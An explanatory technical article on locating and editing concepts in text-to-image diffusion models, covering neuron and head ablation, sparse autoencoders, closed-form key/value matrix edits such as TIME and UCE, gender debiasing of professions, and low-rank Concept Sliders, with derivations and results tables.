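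Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. So different heads can link the same word to different meanings in one picture, although this is a single example.

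### Removing a style by dropping neurons

In the LocoGen paper, Basu and colleagues studied units smaller than heads. Within the layers that control style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they treated each number in the key and value vectors as a neuron. They ranked these neurons by how strongly their activations differed between prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 during generation.

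Basu and colleagues tested six artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. For each, they used CLIP to score how well three kinds of picture matched "style of" the artist: unedited pictures, pictures made with neurons switched off, and pictures made with a different prompt fed to the controlling layers. Switching off neurons lowered the score, and switching off more of them removed more of the style. Fifty neurons are about 4% of the total, so the researchers concluded that knowledge of a style can be localised to a small subset of neurons.

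That conclusion needs a comparison with switching off 50 random neurons, or 50 chosen for another artist. Image quality also fell as they switched off more neurons, which can lower the CLIP score by itself. They also selected the neurons with essentially the same prompts they used for testing, so it is unclear how well the selection works for new prompts.

Basu and colleagues suggest that quality fell because the selected neurons also carry information about other visual attributes.

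### Why one neuron or head serves several concepts

A network can represent a concept as a direction across many neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts:

| Concept | Original vector | Neuron 1 switched off | Van Gogh direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0) |
| Sunflowers | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Night | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) |

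Neuron 1 is the most active neuron for Van Gogh, but switching it off leaves part of his style, damages sunflowers and deletes night. Removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) deletes his style completely and leaves sunflowers intact, because the sunflower direction is at right angles to it. Night overlaps with the removed direction, so it shrinks to 0.6 of its original length.

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time. When there are many dimensions, the overlap can be small. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound of $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ on the number of directions that fit in $d$ dimensions with no overlap above $\epsilon$.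 For 1,280 dimensions and overlaps of up to 0.3, the bound is about 1.8 million.

Heads also have to serve more than one concept. If each of the 34 concepts had 30 relevant heads, there would be 1,020 pairings of a concept with a head, so each of the 128 heads would serve about eight concepts on average. When weakening a head removes copper, that shows the head helps produce copper, but not that it is used only for copper, or even only for materials.

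### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate overlapping directions. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i, \quad \text{with most } s_i = 0$$

Each feature $f_i$ is a direction, and $s_i$ is its strength. An encoder computes the strengths, keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. A decoder adds up the corresponding features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of $h$ and uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

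Surkov and colleagues applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. The text enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. They switched off one block at a time, chose the four that seemed to affect the picture most, and trained separate autoencoders on what each added to the image features. Their main autoencoders have 5,120 features, four times the number of input dimensions, and use up to 160 at each position. Every block also contains self-attention and feed-forward layers, so a feature found there may not come from cross-attention.

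Many features had a recognisable meaning. For example, one added tiger texture to whatever region the researchers painted. They used CLIP to measure how similar the images that strongly activated a feature were to each other. In one block, the average similarity was 0.76 for autoencoder features and 0.65 for neurons. Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. Principal components of the activations reached at most 0.66.

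A recognisable feature may still miss many instances of its concept. For that block, GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature, and Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, a feature was active somewhere in 60% of its images, compared with a random baseline of 6%.

To test control, they ran the model from identical noise on pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny", then subtracted some of the bunny's features and added some of the pig's. Across 296 pairs in nine categories, they compared transferring autoencoder features, neurons or the whole difference in activations. For a given amount of change in the picture, measured by LPIPS, autoencoder features gave the best match with the new prompt in every category except deleting objects, where the object often moved to another place instead.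 Transferring the whole difference was also highly effective, so the autoencoder mainly makes the change more selective.

The selected features from one late block were most often relevant to colour, material, background and style, and those from the block before it to objects and details. How important a block appears depends partly on the test. An earlier block strongly affected composition when the researchers changed its features by hand, but the automatic selection rarely picked it.

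Features in the style block also interfered less with the rest of the image. When Surkov and colleagues turned them down, pixel colours changed by 125 on average inside the area where the feature was active and by 27 outside it. In the composition block, the changes were 148 and 116. (These figures follow the paper's text; the table caption reverses the two labels.) A composition feature can hardly change one region alone, so it isn't fair to require a small effect elsewhere for every concept.

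The features also worked in the original SDXL without further training. But *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries, so a dictionary is not a definitive list of the model's concepts.

In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that removing a concept by changing neurons is too coarse because neurons serve several concepts. They instead use autoencoder features to work out what a single block should output without the concept, then train the block to produce that output. Features related to nudity were strongly active in one of the four blocks they examined, which they take as evidence of localisation. Yet they also describe concepts as distributed across several cross-attention blocks. Both can be true if a concept appears in several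 blocks but one of them is a good place to change it.

### Singular vectors of the weights

Instead of studying activations, researchers can break up the weights directly. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$xW = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(x \cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

Each part adds $v_i$ to the output, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and by how much of the input $x$ lies along $u_i$.

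SVDiff, a 2023 method for fine-tuning diffusion models, kept the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ fixed and trained only the singular values. If a model can learn a new subject this way, it can do so by changing only the strength of directions it already has, though each direction doesn't necessarily have a meaning people could name.

Gentile and colleagues tried to name such directions in CLIP's image encoder. They multiplied each attention head's value and output matrices together, decomposed the result, and described each singular vector as a combination of a few text concepts. One vector matched "pink red" and "red telephone", and another matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They could strengthen or suppress concepts without training data by changing the singular values. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the strength of existing directions, which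 fits the approach behind SVDiff.

This is only indirect evidence about image generation, because Stable Diffusion does not use CLIP's image encoder. Gentile and colleagues could name the vectors because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, but the features inside a U-Net are not in such a space. Singular vectors are also at right angles to each other, so they cannot match every concept when concept directions overlap.

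### Testing whether a concept occupies a subspace

Switching off 50 neurons removes a 50-dimensional subspace, and subtracting one autoencoder feature changes the activation along a one-dimensional subspace. The same tests can therefore apply to both. If $P$ is the projection onto a subspace, any activation splits into a part inside it and a part outside it:

$$h = Ph + (I - P)h$$

To show that a concept occupies the subspace, a researcher would need four results:

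1. **Removal.** Keeping only $(I-P)h$ deletes the concept from the picture, even when the prompt uses different words for it.
2. **Restoration.** Putting $Ph$ back, or adding it to a run without the concept, makes the concept appear.
3. **Survival of other concepts.** The rest of the picture, and pictures of other things, stay the same.
4. **A random control.** A random subspace of equal size has neither effect.

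A random subspace of the same dimension is a fairer control if removing it changes the vector by the same amount as removing the chosen subspace. A random 50-dimensional subspace of a 1,280-dimensional space contains, on average, about 4% of a vector's squared length. If the chosen subspace contains 40%, removing it changes the vector much more, and the size of that change alone may ruin the concept.

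The main experiments on image generation cover different parts of this list:

| Study | Removal | Restoration | Other concepts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2024 (heads) | Yes, by reversing attention maps | Strengthened concepts already in the prompt | Measured changes to the background when editing objects | Three random orders of heads |
| Basu and colleagues (neurons) | Yes, partly | No | Saw a loss of image quality | Unedited pictures and a different prompt in the same layers |
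| Surkov and colleagues (autoencoder features) | Yes, but less reliably for whole objects | Added features to other pictures | Measured overall change and change outside the active area | Neurons and whole activation differences |

None of the three studies compared a concept's subspace with random subspaces that changed the activations equally strongly. Park and colleagues came closest to this control, and Surkov and colleagues tested removal and addition most directly. The table omits the 2026 study of selected attention maps because it only read the maps, without changing the model.

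With superposition, even a correctly identified subspace may fail a strict version of the third test. In the example with two neurons, (0.8, 0.6) is exactly the direction for Van Gogh, but removing it also shortens the vector for night by 40%. A researcher therefore has to report how much each related concept changes, because an average over unrelated prompts could hide the damage.

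## What can be changed by rewriting the key and value matrices?

Someone editing a model can change what its layers receive when the prompt names a concept, even if they cannot find a head or neuron used only for that concept. In a U-Net model, a token's key and value depend only on its text vector and on $W_K$ and $W_V$, so each matrix works like a lookup table from text vectors to keys or values.

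The outputs of a matrix depend on one another because $W(x + y) = Wx + Wy$, whereas the entries of an ordinary table can be changed independently. The main difficulty is therefore that changing the output for one word can also change the outputs for related words.

### Moving one prompt onto another

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed an early closed-form edit of these matrices, called TIME. It takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". After the edit, the model should draw blue roses even when the prompt doesn't mention a colour. The method has three steps:

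1. Encode both prompts and pair each token of the source with the same token in the destination. The token "blue" has no partner, so TIME discards it. Its meaning survives in the destination's vector for "roses", because the text encoder mixes information between tokens.
2. For each pair, use the old matrix $W$ to compute the destination's output, $v_i^* = W c_i^*$.
3. Find the new matrix $W'$ that minimises

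$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert_F^2$$

where $c_i$ are the source vectors. The first term is small when the source vectors produce the destination's outputs. The second is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights, multiplied by $\lambda$, so it is small when the new matrix stays close to the old one. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda (W' - W) = 0$$

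Collecting the terms that contain $W'$ gives the solution:

$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Orgad and colleagues applied this formula separately to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. These matrices hold 2.2% of the model's parameters, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds.

The case of a single source vector $c$ shows how the edit spreads. For any text vector $x$,

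$$W'x = Wx + \frac{c \cdot x}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\,(v^* - Wc)$$

Every input moves along the same line, and its overlap with $c$ determines how far. If $c$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, "roses" moves 91% of the way to its target, and a word whose overlap with "roses" is 0.3 moves by 27% of that full distance. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 lowers these figures to 50% and 15%. Their ratio stays the same, so here raising $\lambda$ weakens the edit without making it more selective.

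### How far a TIME edit spreads

Orgad and colleagues built a test set of 147 pairs of source and destination prompts, such as "a dog" and "a green dog". Each pair comes with five related prompts that the edit should change and five neighbouring prompts that it should not. For example, after the dog edit, a puppy should be green but a cat should not. They dropped 43 pairs because Stable Diffusion could not reliably draw the destination even when prompted for it directly. For the rest, they generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to decide whether each image better matched the source or the destination.

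| Measure | Desired result | Unedited model | TIME | Unedited model with ideal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Source prompt produces the destination | 10.50% | 88.10% | 98.08% |
| Generality | Related prompts change too | 12.33% | 69.04% | 94.72% |
| Specificity | Neighbouring prompts stay the same | 90.13% | 68.34% | 90.13% |

The edits usually worked and often carried over to related prompts, but specificity fell by about 22 percentage points. Despite this damage, scores on ordinary captions barely changed, with FID going from 12.67 to 12.10 and the CLIP score from 31.24 to 30.88. This fits the formula, because concepts close to the edited one have overlapping text vectors and change with it, while most captions are about something else.

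In a smaller test on eight pairs, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 lowered generality from 67.8% to 33.1% and raised specificity from 65.4% to 74.5%. Editing only the value matrices at $\lambda = 0.1$ gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity. So changing the keys as well seems to help an edit carry over to related prompts, but also to make it affect more of the neighbouring prompts that it should leave unchanged.

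TIME works less well with many edits at once. When Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits to one model, efficacy was still 89%, but specificity was only 47%.

### Naming the concepts to preserve

TIME's penalty discourages all changes to the matrix equally, whether they affect a common word or a text vector that no prompt would ever produce. Gandikota and colleagues let the editor name the concepts that need protection. Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, and minimises

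$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{P} W c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the edited and preserved vectors together span the whole text space. With too few concepts, many matrices would fit equally well, so Gandikota and colleagues also preserve each coordinate axis. Preserving every axis with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda I$ to the second bracket. This term is TIME's penalty, so TIME is UCE with no preserved concepts. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, write the preserved concepts and the penalty as two terms with separately adjustable weights.

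The same formula serves several purposes, depending on the target $v_i^*$:

| Purpose | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | $Wc_*$, the output of another concept | An artist's name gets the output of "art" |
| Debiasing | $W(c_i + \alpha_1 a_1 + \alpha_2 a_2 + \dots)$, where each $a$ is the text vector of an attribute | "Doctor" gets adjustable amounts of "male" and "female" |
| Moderating | $Wc_0$, the output of an empty prompt | "Nudity" gets the output of no text at all |

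### The rank of a closed-form edit

Write the new matrix as $W' = W + \Delta W$. Let the columns of $C_E$ and $C_P$ be the edited and preserved vectors, and let the columns of $R$ be the required shifts, $v_i^* - Wc_i$. The required shift for a preserved concept is zero, so its term drops out of the first factor, leaving

$$\Delta W = R\;C_E^\top \big(C_E C_E^\top + C_P C_P^\top\big)^{-1}$$

TIME uses $\lambda I$ in place of $C_P C_P^\top$. Every output of $\Delta W$ is a linear combination of the columns of $R$, which has one column per edited vector. The rank of $\Delta W$ is therefore at most the number of edited vectors, however many concepts the editor preserves.

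This is the form $BA$ of a low-rank adaptor, with $B = R$ and $A$ equal to everything after $R$. An edit of one vector has rank at most one, but a single TIME edit can have a higher rank because TIME pairs every token in four wordings of the prompt. The editor computes an edit from text vectors, without training on pictures, and could multiply it by a scale $\alpha$ to make a slider. Similar edits already existed for language models, and *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) adapted a rank-one version to teach image models new subjects.

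The list of preserved concepts appears only in $A$. It can change which inputs move and how far, but $R$ alone determines the directions.

### Damage to a concept that nobody listed

A two-dimensional example shows how much depends on the list. Let the old matrix be the identity. "Van Gogh" is (1, 0), "art" is (0, 1), and a second painter, whose vector overlaps with both, is (1, 1). The editor wants "Van Gogh" to produce the output of "art", and preserves the second painter. Two conditions, $W'(1, 0) = (0, 1)$ and $W'(1, 1) = (1, 1)$, determine the whole matrix:

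$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps the two axes. "Van Gogh" now produces art in general, and the second painter is unchanged, so both conditions hold exactly. But "art", which the editor did not list, now produces (1, 0), the original output for "Van Gogh". This happens because the row $A = (1, -1)$ gives zero for the second painter, as required, but −1 for "art", so "art" moves in the opposite direction to "Van Gogh".

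The results change with the list of preserved concepts:

| Input | Old output | (1, 1) preserved | (0, 1) preserved | Both preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| "Art" (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Second painter (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (2/3, 4/3) |

If the edit preserves "art" itself, the output for "art" stays the same, and no input can produce Van Gogh's old output because the first number of every output is now 0. The second painter's output loses the part it shared with Van Gogh's, which the editor may or may not want.

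Preserving both concepts conflicts with the edit. The vector for "Van Gogh", (1, 0), equals the difference between the two preserved vectors, (1, 1) and (0, 1), so fixing their outputs also fixes the output of "Van Gogh". The formula minimizes the total error, which moves "Van Gogh" only two thirds of the way to its target and changes both preserved concepts. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so more concepts can be preserved without conflict, but a long enough list can cause the same problem.

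In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of interference to adding $\Delta W$ to the weights, because that changes the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. They instead transform the whole matrix in a way that preserves both. But the swap in the example also preserves both, and "art" still gets Van Gogh's output. The concepts to protect therefore still need to be chosen well, and Sun and colleagues' method includes a broad preservation term computed from a large set of captions.

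### Erasing hundreds of artists

To test UCE on a large scale, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them from Stable Diffusion and preserved the rest. They then generated pictures for ordinary captions, and used LPIPS to measure how far these differed from the original model's pictures:

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
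| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | None | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The model loses its ability to draw ordinary scenes well once the edits have erased somewhere between 100 and 500 artists. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum number of artists to keep its general abilities.

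A simpler explanation is algebraic. In Stable Diffusion 1, a text vector has 768 numbers, so an edit of 500 vectors can change the outputs along as many as 500 of 768 independent directions, and few captions would be unaffected. The list of preserved artists also shrinks as the number of erased artists grows, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The list clearly matters, though, because even when the researchers erased only ten artists, they had to preserve about 500 others to keep interference with unlisted artists close to zero.

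Objects seem easier to erase than painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, such as French horns and parachutes, one at a time and without naming any concepts to preserve. An image-recognition network identified the requested object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures. After the edits, it identified the erased object in 2.6% of pictures and the other objects in 79.8%. These objects are less alike than two painters, so their text vectors may overlap less.

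UCE is much weaker on a larger model. When Novello and Tonello used it to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, the CLIP score for the style fell only from 33.81 to 33.56, and CLIP still recognised the style in 86% of pictures, down from 100%. They attribute this to the number of weights in the key and value matrices, which grows from 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. That cannot be the whole explanation, because each row of a matrix is solved for separately, so adding rows does not make the equations harder to solve. Another possible reason is that SDXL also feeds a summary vector of the prompt into the U-Net outside cross-attention, where UCE changes nothing.

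### Balancing the pictures of a profession

Closed-form edits can also change how often an attribute appears. For "a photo of a CEO", only 4% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed women. Orgad and colleagues measured this bias as

$$\Delta_p = \frac{|F_p - 50|}{50}$$

where $F_p$ is the percentage of pictures of profession $p$ that show women, as classified by CLIP. An even split scores 0, and pictures of only one gender score 1.

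To reduce gender bias, TIME moves "a CEO" towards "a female CEO", with $\lambda$ chosen to give an even split of men and women on one test prompt. Over 35 professions, each edited in its own copy of the model, the average bias on other prompts fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 2.4% to 49.6% for farmers, but for teachers it overshot an even split, falling from 84.8% to 35.2%. Debiasing "physician" also affected surgeons and neurologists, while "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women.

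When the researchers edited all the professions in one model, the bias fell only to 0.48 because the edits interfered with one another. For example, an edit that made the model show software developers as women more often also made it show CEOs as women more often.

Gandikota and colleagues used UCE's list of preserved concepts to limit this problem. Their procedure generates sample pictures for each profession, measures the gender split, and adjusts the amounts of "male" and "female" in the target. Once a profession is within five percentage points of an even split, the procedure adds it to the list and continues with the others. In their comparison, average bias was 0.67 for the original model, 0.44 for TIME, 0.31 for TIME with a preservation term, and 0.22 for UCE. Preservation therefore accounts for more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME.

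A bias of 0.22 corresponds to a split of 61 to 39. Some professions remained far from even, such as developers at 0.51. CLIP classified the pictures both during tuning and in the final test, so the result would not reveal any systematic mistakes in its classifications. Although each update has a closed form, finding the right targets takes repeated rounds of generating pictures.

### Editing only a few layers

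TIME and UCE normally change every cross-attention layer. LocoEdit, by Basu and colleagues, changes only the few layers that LocoGen finds, using a formula like TIME's. To remove Van Gogh's style, it maps the last token of his name to the matching token of a prompt without the style.

The edits worked in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and OpenJourney. Measured by CLIP scores, pictures matched the removed styles and objects less well and the corrected facts better. The effect on styles was larger in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did about as well as other editing methods for styles, better for facts and slightly worse for objects. Basu and colleagues attribute the result for objects to LocoEdit often changing an object's distinctive features but leaving the rest of it.

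The edits changed unrelated pictures little on average. On 320 simple prompts, such as an object on a beach or in a forest, the CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder, scored 29.61 after the style edit and 29.32 after the object edit.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) credits LocoEdit with reducing interference by editing only the relevant parts of the model. There is little direct evidence for this. Basu and colleagues compared editing the located layers with editing every layer only in example pictures of objects and facts, and they report no scores for the comparison. In some of those pictures, editing every layer gave the wrong result. Their results show that editing a few layers can be enough, but they don't measure how much damage this avoids.

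LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd. The edited model produced images that made little sense for the prompt. Basu and colleagues suspect the cause is DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, where every token can attend to every other, spreading information about Van Gogh well beyond the last token of his name. In CLIP, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but tokens after "Gogh" can still attend to it, so this difference may not fully explain the failure.

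### What a successful edit proves

The prompt reaches the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 only through the key and value matrices, so editing these matrices can change styles, objects, facts and the gender of a doctor in generated images. Such edits show that the matrices can control an attribute, but not that they contain the information needed to draw it.

The edits suggest that much of this information is outside the key and value matrices. Every target in TIME and UCE is an output that the old matrix already gives for some other text vector or combination of text vectors. TIME can turn roses blue because the rest of the network can already draw blue roses when it receives the right keys and values. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model drew the destination prompt and how well the edit worked, and they point out that TIME cannot teach a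 model to draw something it cannot already draw.

UCE erases an artist's style by changing what the key and value matrices output for the artist's name, but the later layers that turned the old output into brushstrokes keep their weights. The style can return if another text vector produces an output close to the old one, as "art" does for Van Gogh in the two-dimensional example.

LocoEdit's success also supports localisation less than an independent result would. LocoGen picks layers where feeding in the keys and values of "a painting" removes Van Gogh's style. LocoEdit then changes the weights of those layers so that his name produces nearly the same keys and values. If the first intervention works, the second should usually work too.

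*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps to choose where to edit it. The paper compared causal tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. Once the analysis accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success. An edit could therefore work well in a layer where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

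## How is a low-rank direction for one attribute trained?

TIME and UCE redirect a word to an output that some other text already produces. A slider has to change an attribute by degrees while leaving the face, pose and background as they were. In *Concept Sliders* (posted November 2023, published at ECCV 2024), Gandikota and colleagues trained a separate low-rank adaptor for each attribute. They worked mainly with SDXL and did some tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

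### From a probability to a training target

Let $P(X \mid c)$ be the probability that the model draws picture $X$ when the prompt is the target concept $c$, such as "person". The new model should draw more pictures that show an attribute $c_+$ ("old") and fewer that show its opposite $c_-$ ("young"):

$$P^*(X \mid c) \propto P(X \mid c)\left(\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength. If "old" is three times as probable as "young" for some picture, the picture gets three times its original weight when $\eta = 1$ and nine times when $\eta = 2$.

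A diffusion model doesn't give these probabilities directly, so the formula has to be turned into noise predictions. By Bayes' rule, $P(c_+ \mid X) = P(X \mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$, and the same holds for $c_-$. In the ratio, $P(X)$ cancels, and $P(c_+)/P(c_-)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the picture. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $X$ leaves

$$\nabla \log P^*(X \mid c) = \nabla \log P(X \mid c) + \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P(X \mid c_+) - \nabla \log P(X \mid c_-)\big)$$

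Each gradient, called a score, points towards more probable pictures. For a noisy latent $z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\epsilon$, the score is approximately $-\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)/b_t$, because a noisy picture becomes more probable when some of its noise goes away. Substituting this and dropping the common factor gives the target for training:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_-)\big)$$

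The derivation is not exact at every noise level. The last formula reweights the noisy pictures, which gives a slightly different distribution from reweighting clean pictures and then adding noise.

This is the same subtraction as in classifier-free guidance. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the frozen model predicts 0.5 for "person", 0.6 for "old person" and 0.4 for "young person". With $\eta = 4$, the target is $0.5 + 4 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 1.3$. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the model with the adaptor predicts about 1.3 when the prompt says only "person". After training, one pass through the network gives a result that would otherwise require a separate prediction for each prompt.

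Training needs no photographs. The noisy latents come from partly denoising random noise with the prompt "person", and the targets come from the frozen model. A text slider therefore depends on the differences the model already produces between the slider's prompts, much as TIME depends on what the unedited model can draw. Someone also has to name the attribute first. Gandikota (2025) set out to remove this requirement in *SliderSpace*.

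### Keeping age separate from race and gender

The difference between "old person" and "young person" includes whatever else the model associates with age. If the model draws old people as men more often than it does young people, the difference might be 1 in age and 0.5 in maleness. A slider trained on that difference would turn some women into men as it aged them.

Gandikota and colleagues reduce this with preservation prompts, which add the same term $p$ to both sides of the subtraction:

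$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) + \eta \sum_{p} \big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, (c_-, p))\big)$$

With $p$ = "female", the model compares "old female person" with "young female person". Both prompts specify the gender, so it mostly cancels and the difference is close to (1, 0). Adding the term for "male" gives a total near (2, 0). (The formula adds the differences up, so a longer list also makes the shift larger unless $\eta$ goes down.)

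Each term holds constant only the attribute it names. The pair "old Asian person" and "young Asian person" keeps race fixed, but the model may still draw the old person as a man more often than the young one. Prompts that name both race and gender, such as "old Asian woman", would control for both. Attributes the prompts don't name, such as glasses or clothing, can still change with age.

This list only changes the direction the adaptor learns. Unlike UCE's list of preserved concepts, it adds no penalty for changing what the listed words produce, and training doesn't measure how the adaptor affects a prompt about a car. This matters less than it would for a permanent edit because the original weights stay frozen and the user can set the slider to zero.

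### Training from pairs of images

Some attributes are hard to put into words, such as a particular shape of eyebrow. For these, Gandikota and colleagues use pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. Practitioners had already built similar controls by training one adaptor too closely on each picture and merging the two. *Concept Sliders* trains a single adaptor in both directions at once. If picture $A$ has small eyes and picture $B$ has large ones, the loss is

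$$L = \lVert \epsilon_{-}(z_t^A, t, \varnothing) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{+}(z_t^B, t, \varnothing) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_-$ is the prediction with the adaptor at a negative scale, and $\epsilon_+$ is the prediction with it at a positive scale of the same magnitude. Both terms are the ordinary denoising loss. The prompt is empty, though a word such as "eyebrows" can be added to focus the change on one part of the face.

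The opposite signs filter out what the two pictures share. Suppose the model's prediction needs a correction of (3, −1) for $A$ and (3, 1) for $B$, where the first number stands for the dark hair in both pictures and the second for eye size. If the adaptor adds $g$ at the positive scale, used for $B$, it adds roughly $-g$ at the negative scale, used for $A$. No $g_1$ gives +3 for both pictures, and the squared error is smallest at $g_1 = 0$. For eye size, $g_2 = 1$ fits both pictures exactly, so the adaptor learns (0, 1), which changes eye size but not hair.

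A handful of pairs is enough: the researchers' project page gives six to eight. In the main test of this method, they trained a slider on pictures of faces with different eye sizes and measured the eye area with a network that divides faces into parts:

| Source of the pictures | Increase in eye area, relative to the original | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Slider | 1.75 | 0.06 |
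| Custom Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.81 | 0.21 |

An increase of 1.75 means that the eyes became 2.75 times as large, the figure the researchers give in their text. The slider nearly reproduced the change in its training pairs and changed little else in the picture. Custom Diffusion, which trains the key and value matrices, often added blonde hair, and Textual Inversion, which learns a vector for a new word, often added blue eyes. Both traits were common in the training pictures with large eyes. Neither method uses the contrast within a pair, so the test is better evidence for the value of that contrast than for the value of low rank.

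Pairs can also come from another image generator. In StyleGAN, an older kind of network, individual neurons control specific features of a face. Gandikota and colleagues changed one neuron at a time, collected the resulting faces and trained sliders on them. One slider changed the cheekbones, another the width of the left side of the face and a third the distance between the eyes. The only evidence for these transfers is example pictures, with no measurements of how closely each slider matches its neuron.

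### An age slider from start to finish

The instructions for the researchers' code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Concept Sliders for Precise Control of Diffusion Models*, use age as their example. An online demo by baulab, the group's account on the platform Hugging Face, supplies the remaining settings:

1. Set the target to "person", the prompt to strengthen to "old person" and the prompt to suppress to "young person", with $\eta = 4$.
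2. List "male, female" as terms to preserve. According to the instructions, the slider otherwise makes old people male. The demo has a checkbox for people that adds five words for race or ethnicity.
3. Attach adaptors of rank 4 to the frozen U-Net and train them for 500 iterations. In the demo this takes about 25 minutes.
4. Write any prompt about a person, choose a seed, and set the slider between −4 and 4.
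5. Choose the denoising step at which the slider switches on.

The demo then generates two pictures from the same seed, one with the slider at zero and one at the chosen strength. The prompt does not have to include the word "old". Gandikota and colleagues tested their "person" sliders on prompts such as "doctor" and "barista", which did not appear in training.

The code divides the slider setting by the rank to get the $\alpha$ in $W_0 + \alpha BA$, as Hu and colleagues did, so a setting of 4 on a rank-4 slider gives $\alpha = 1$. Training uses a setting of 1, so a setting of 4 extrapolates to four times the trained strength. Making someone younger with an age slider requires a negative setting, which is never used when training a text slider.

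Gandikota and colleagues state that raising the scale strengthens an edit just as retraining with a larger $\eta$ would. This can hold only where the network's response is roughly linear. They measured 15 sliders at 12 settings each and found that attributes with a natural opposite, such as expensive and cheap, changed about equally in both directions. For attributes without one, such as wearing no glasses, the negative side had little further effect. A slider that accepts both positive and negative scales may therefore work in only one direction.

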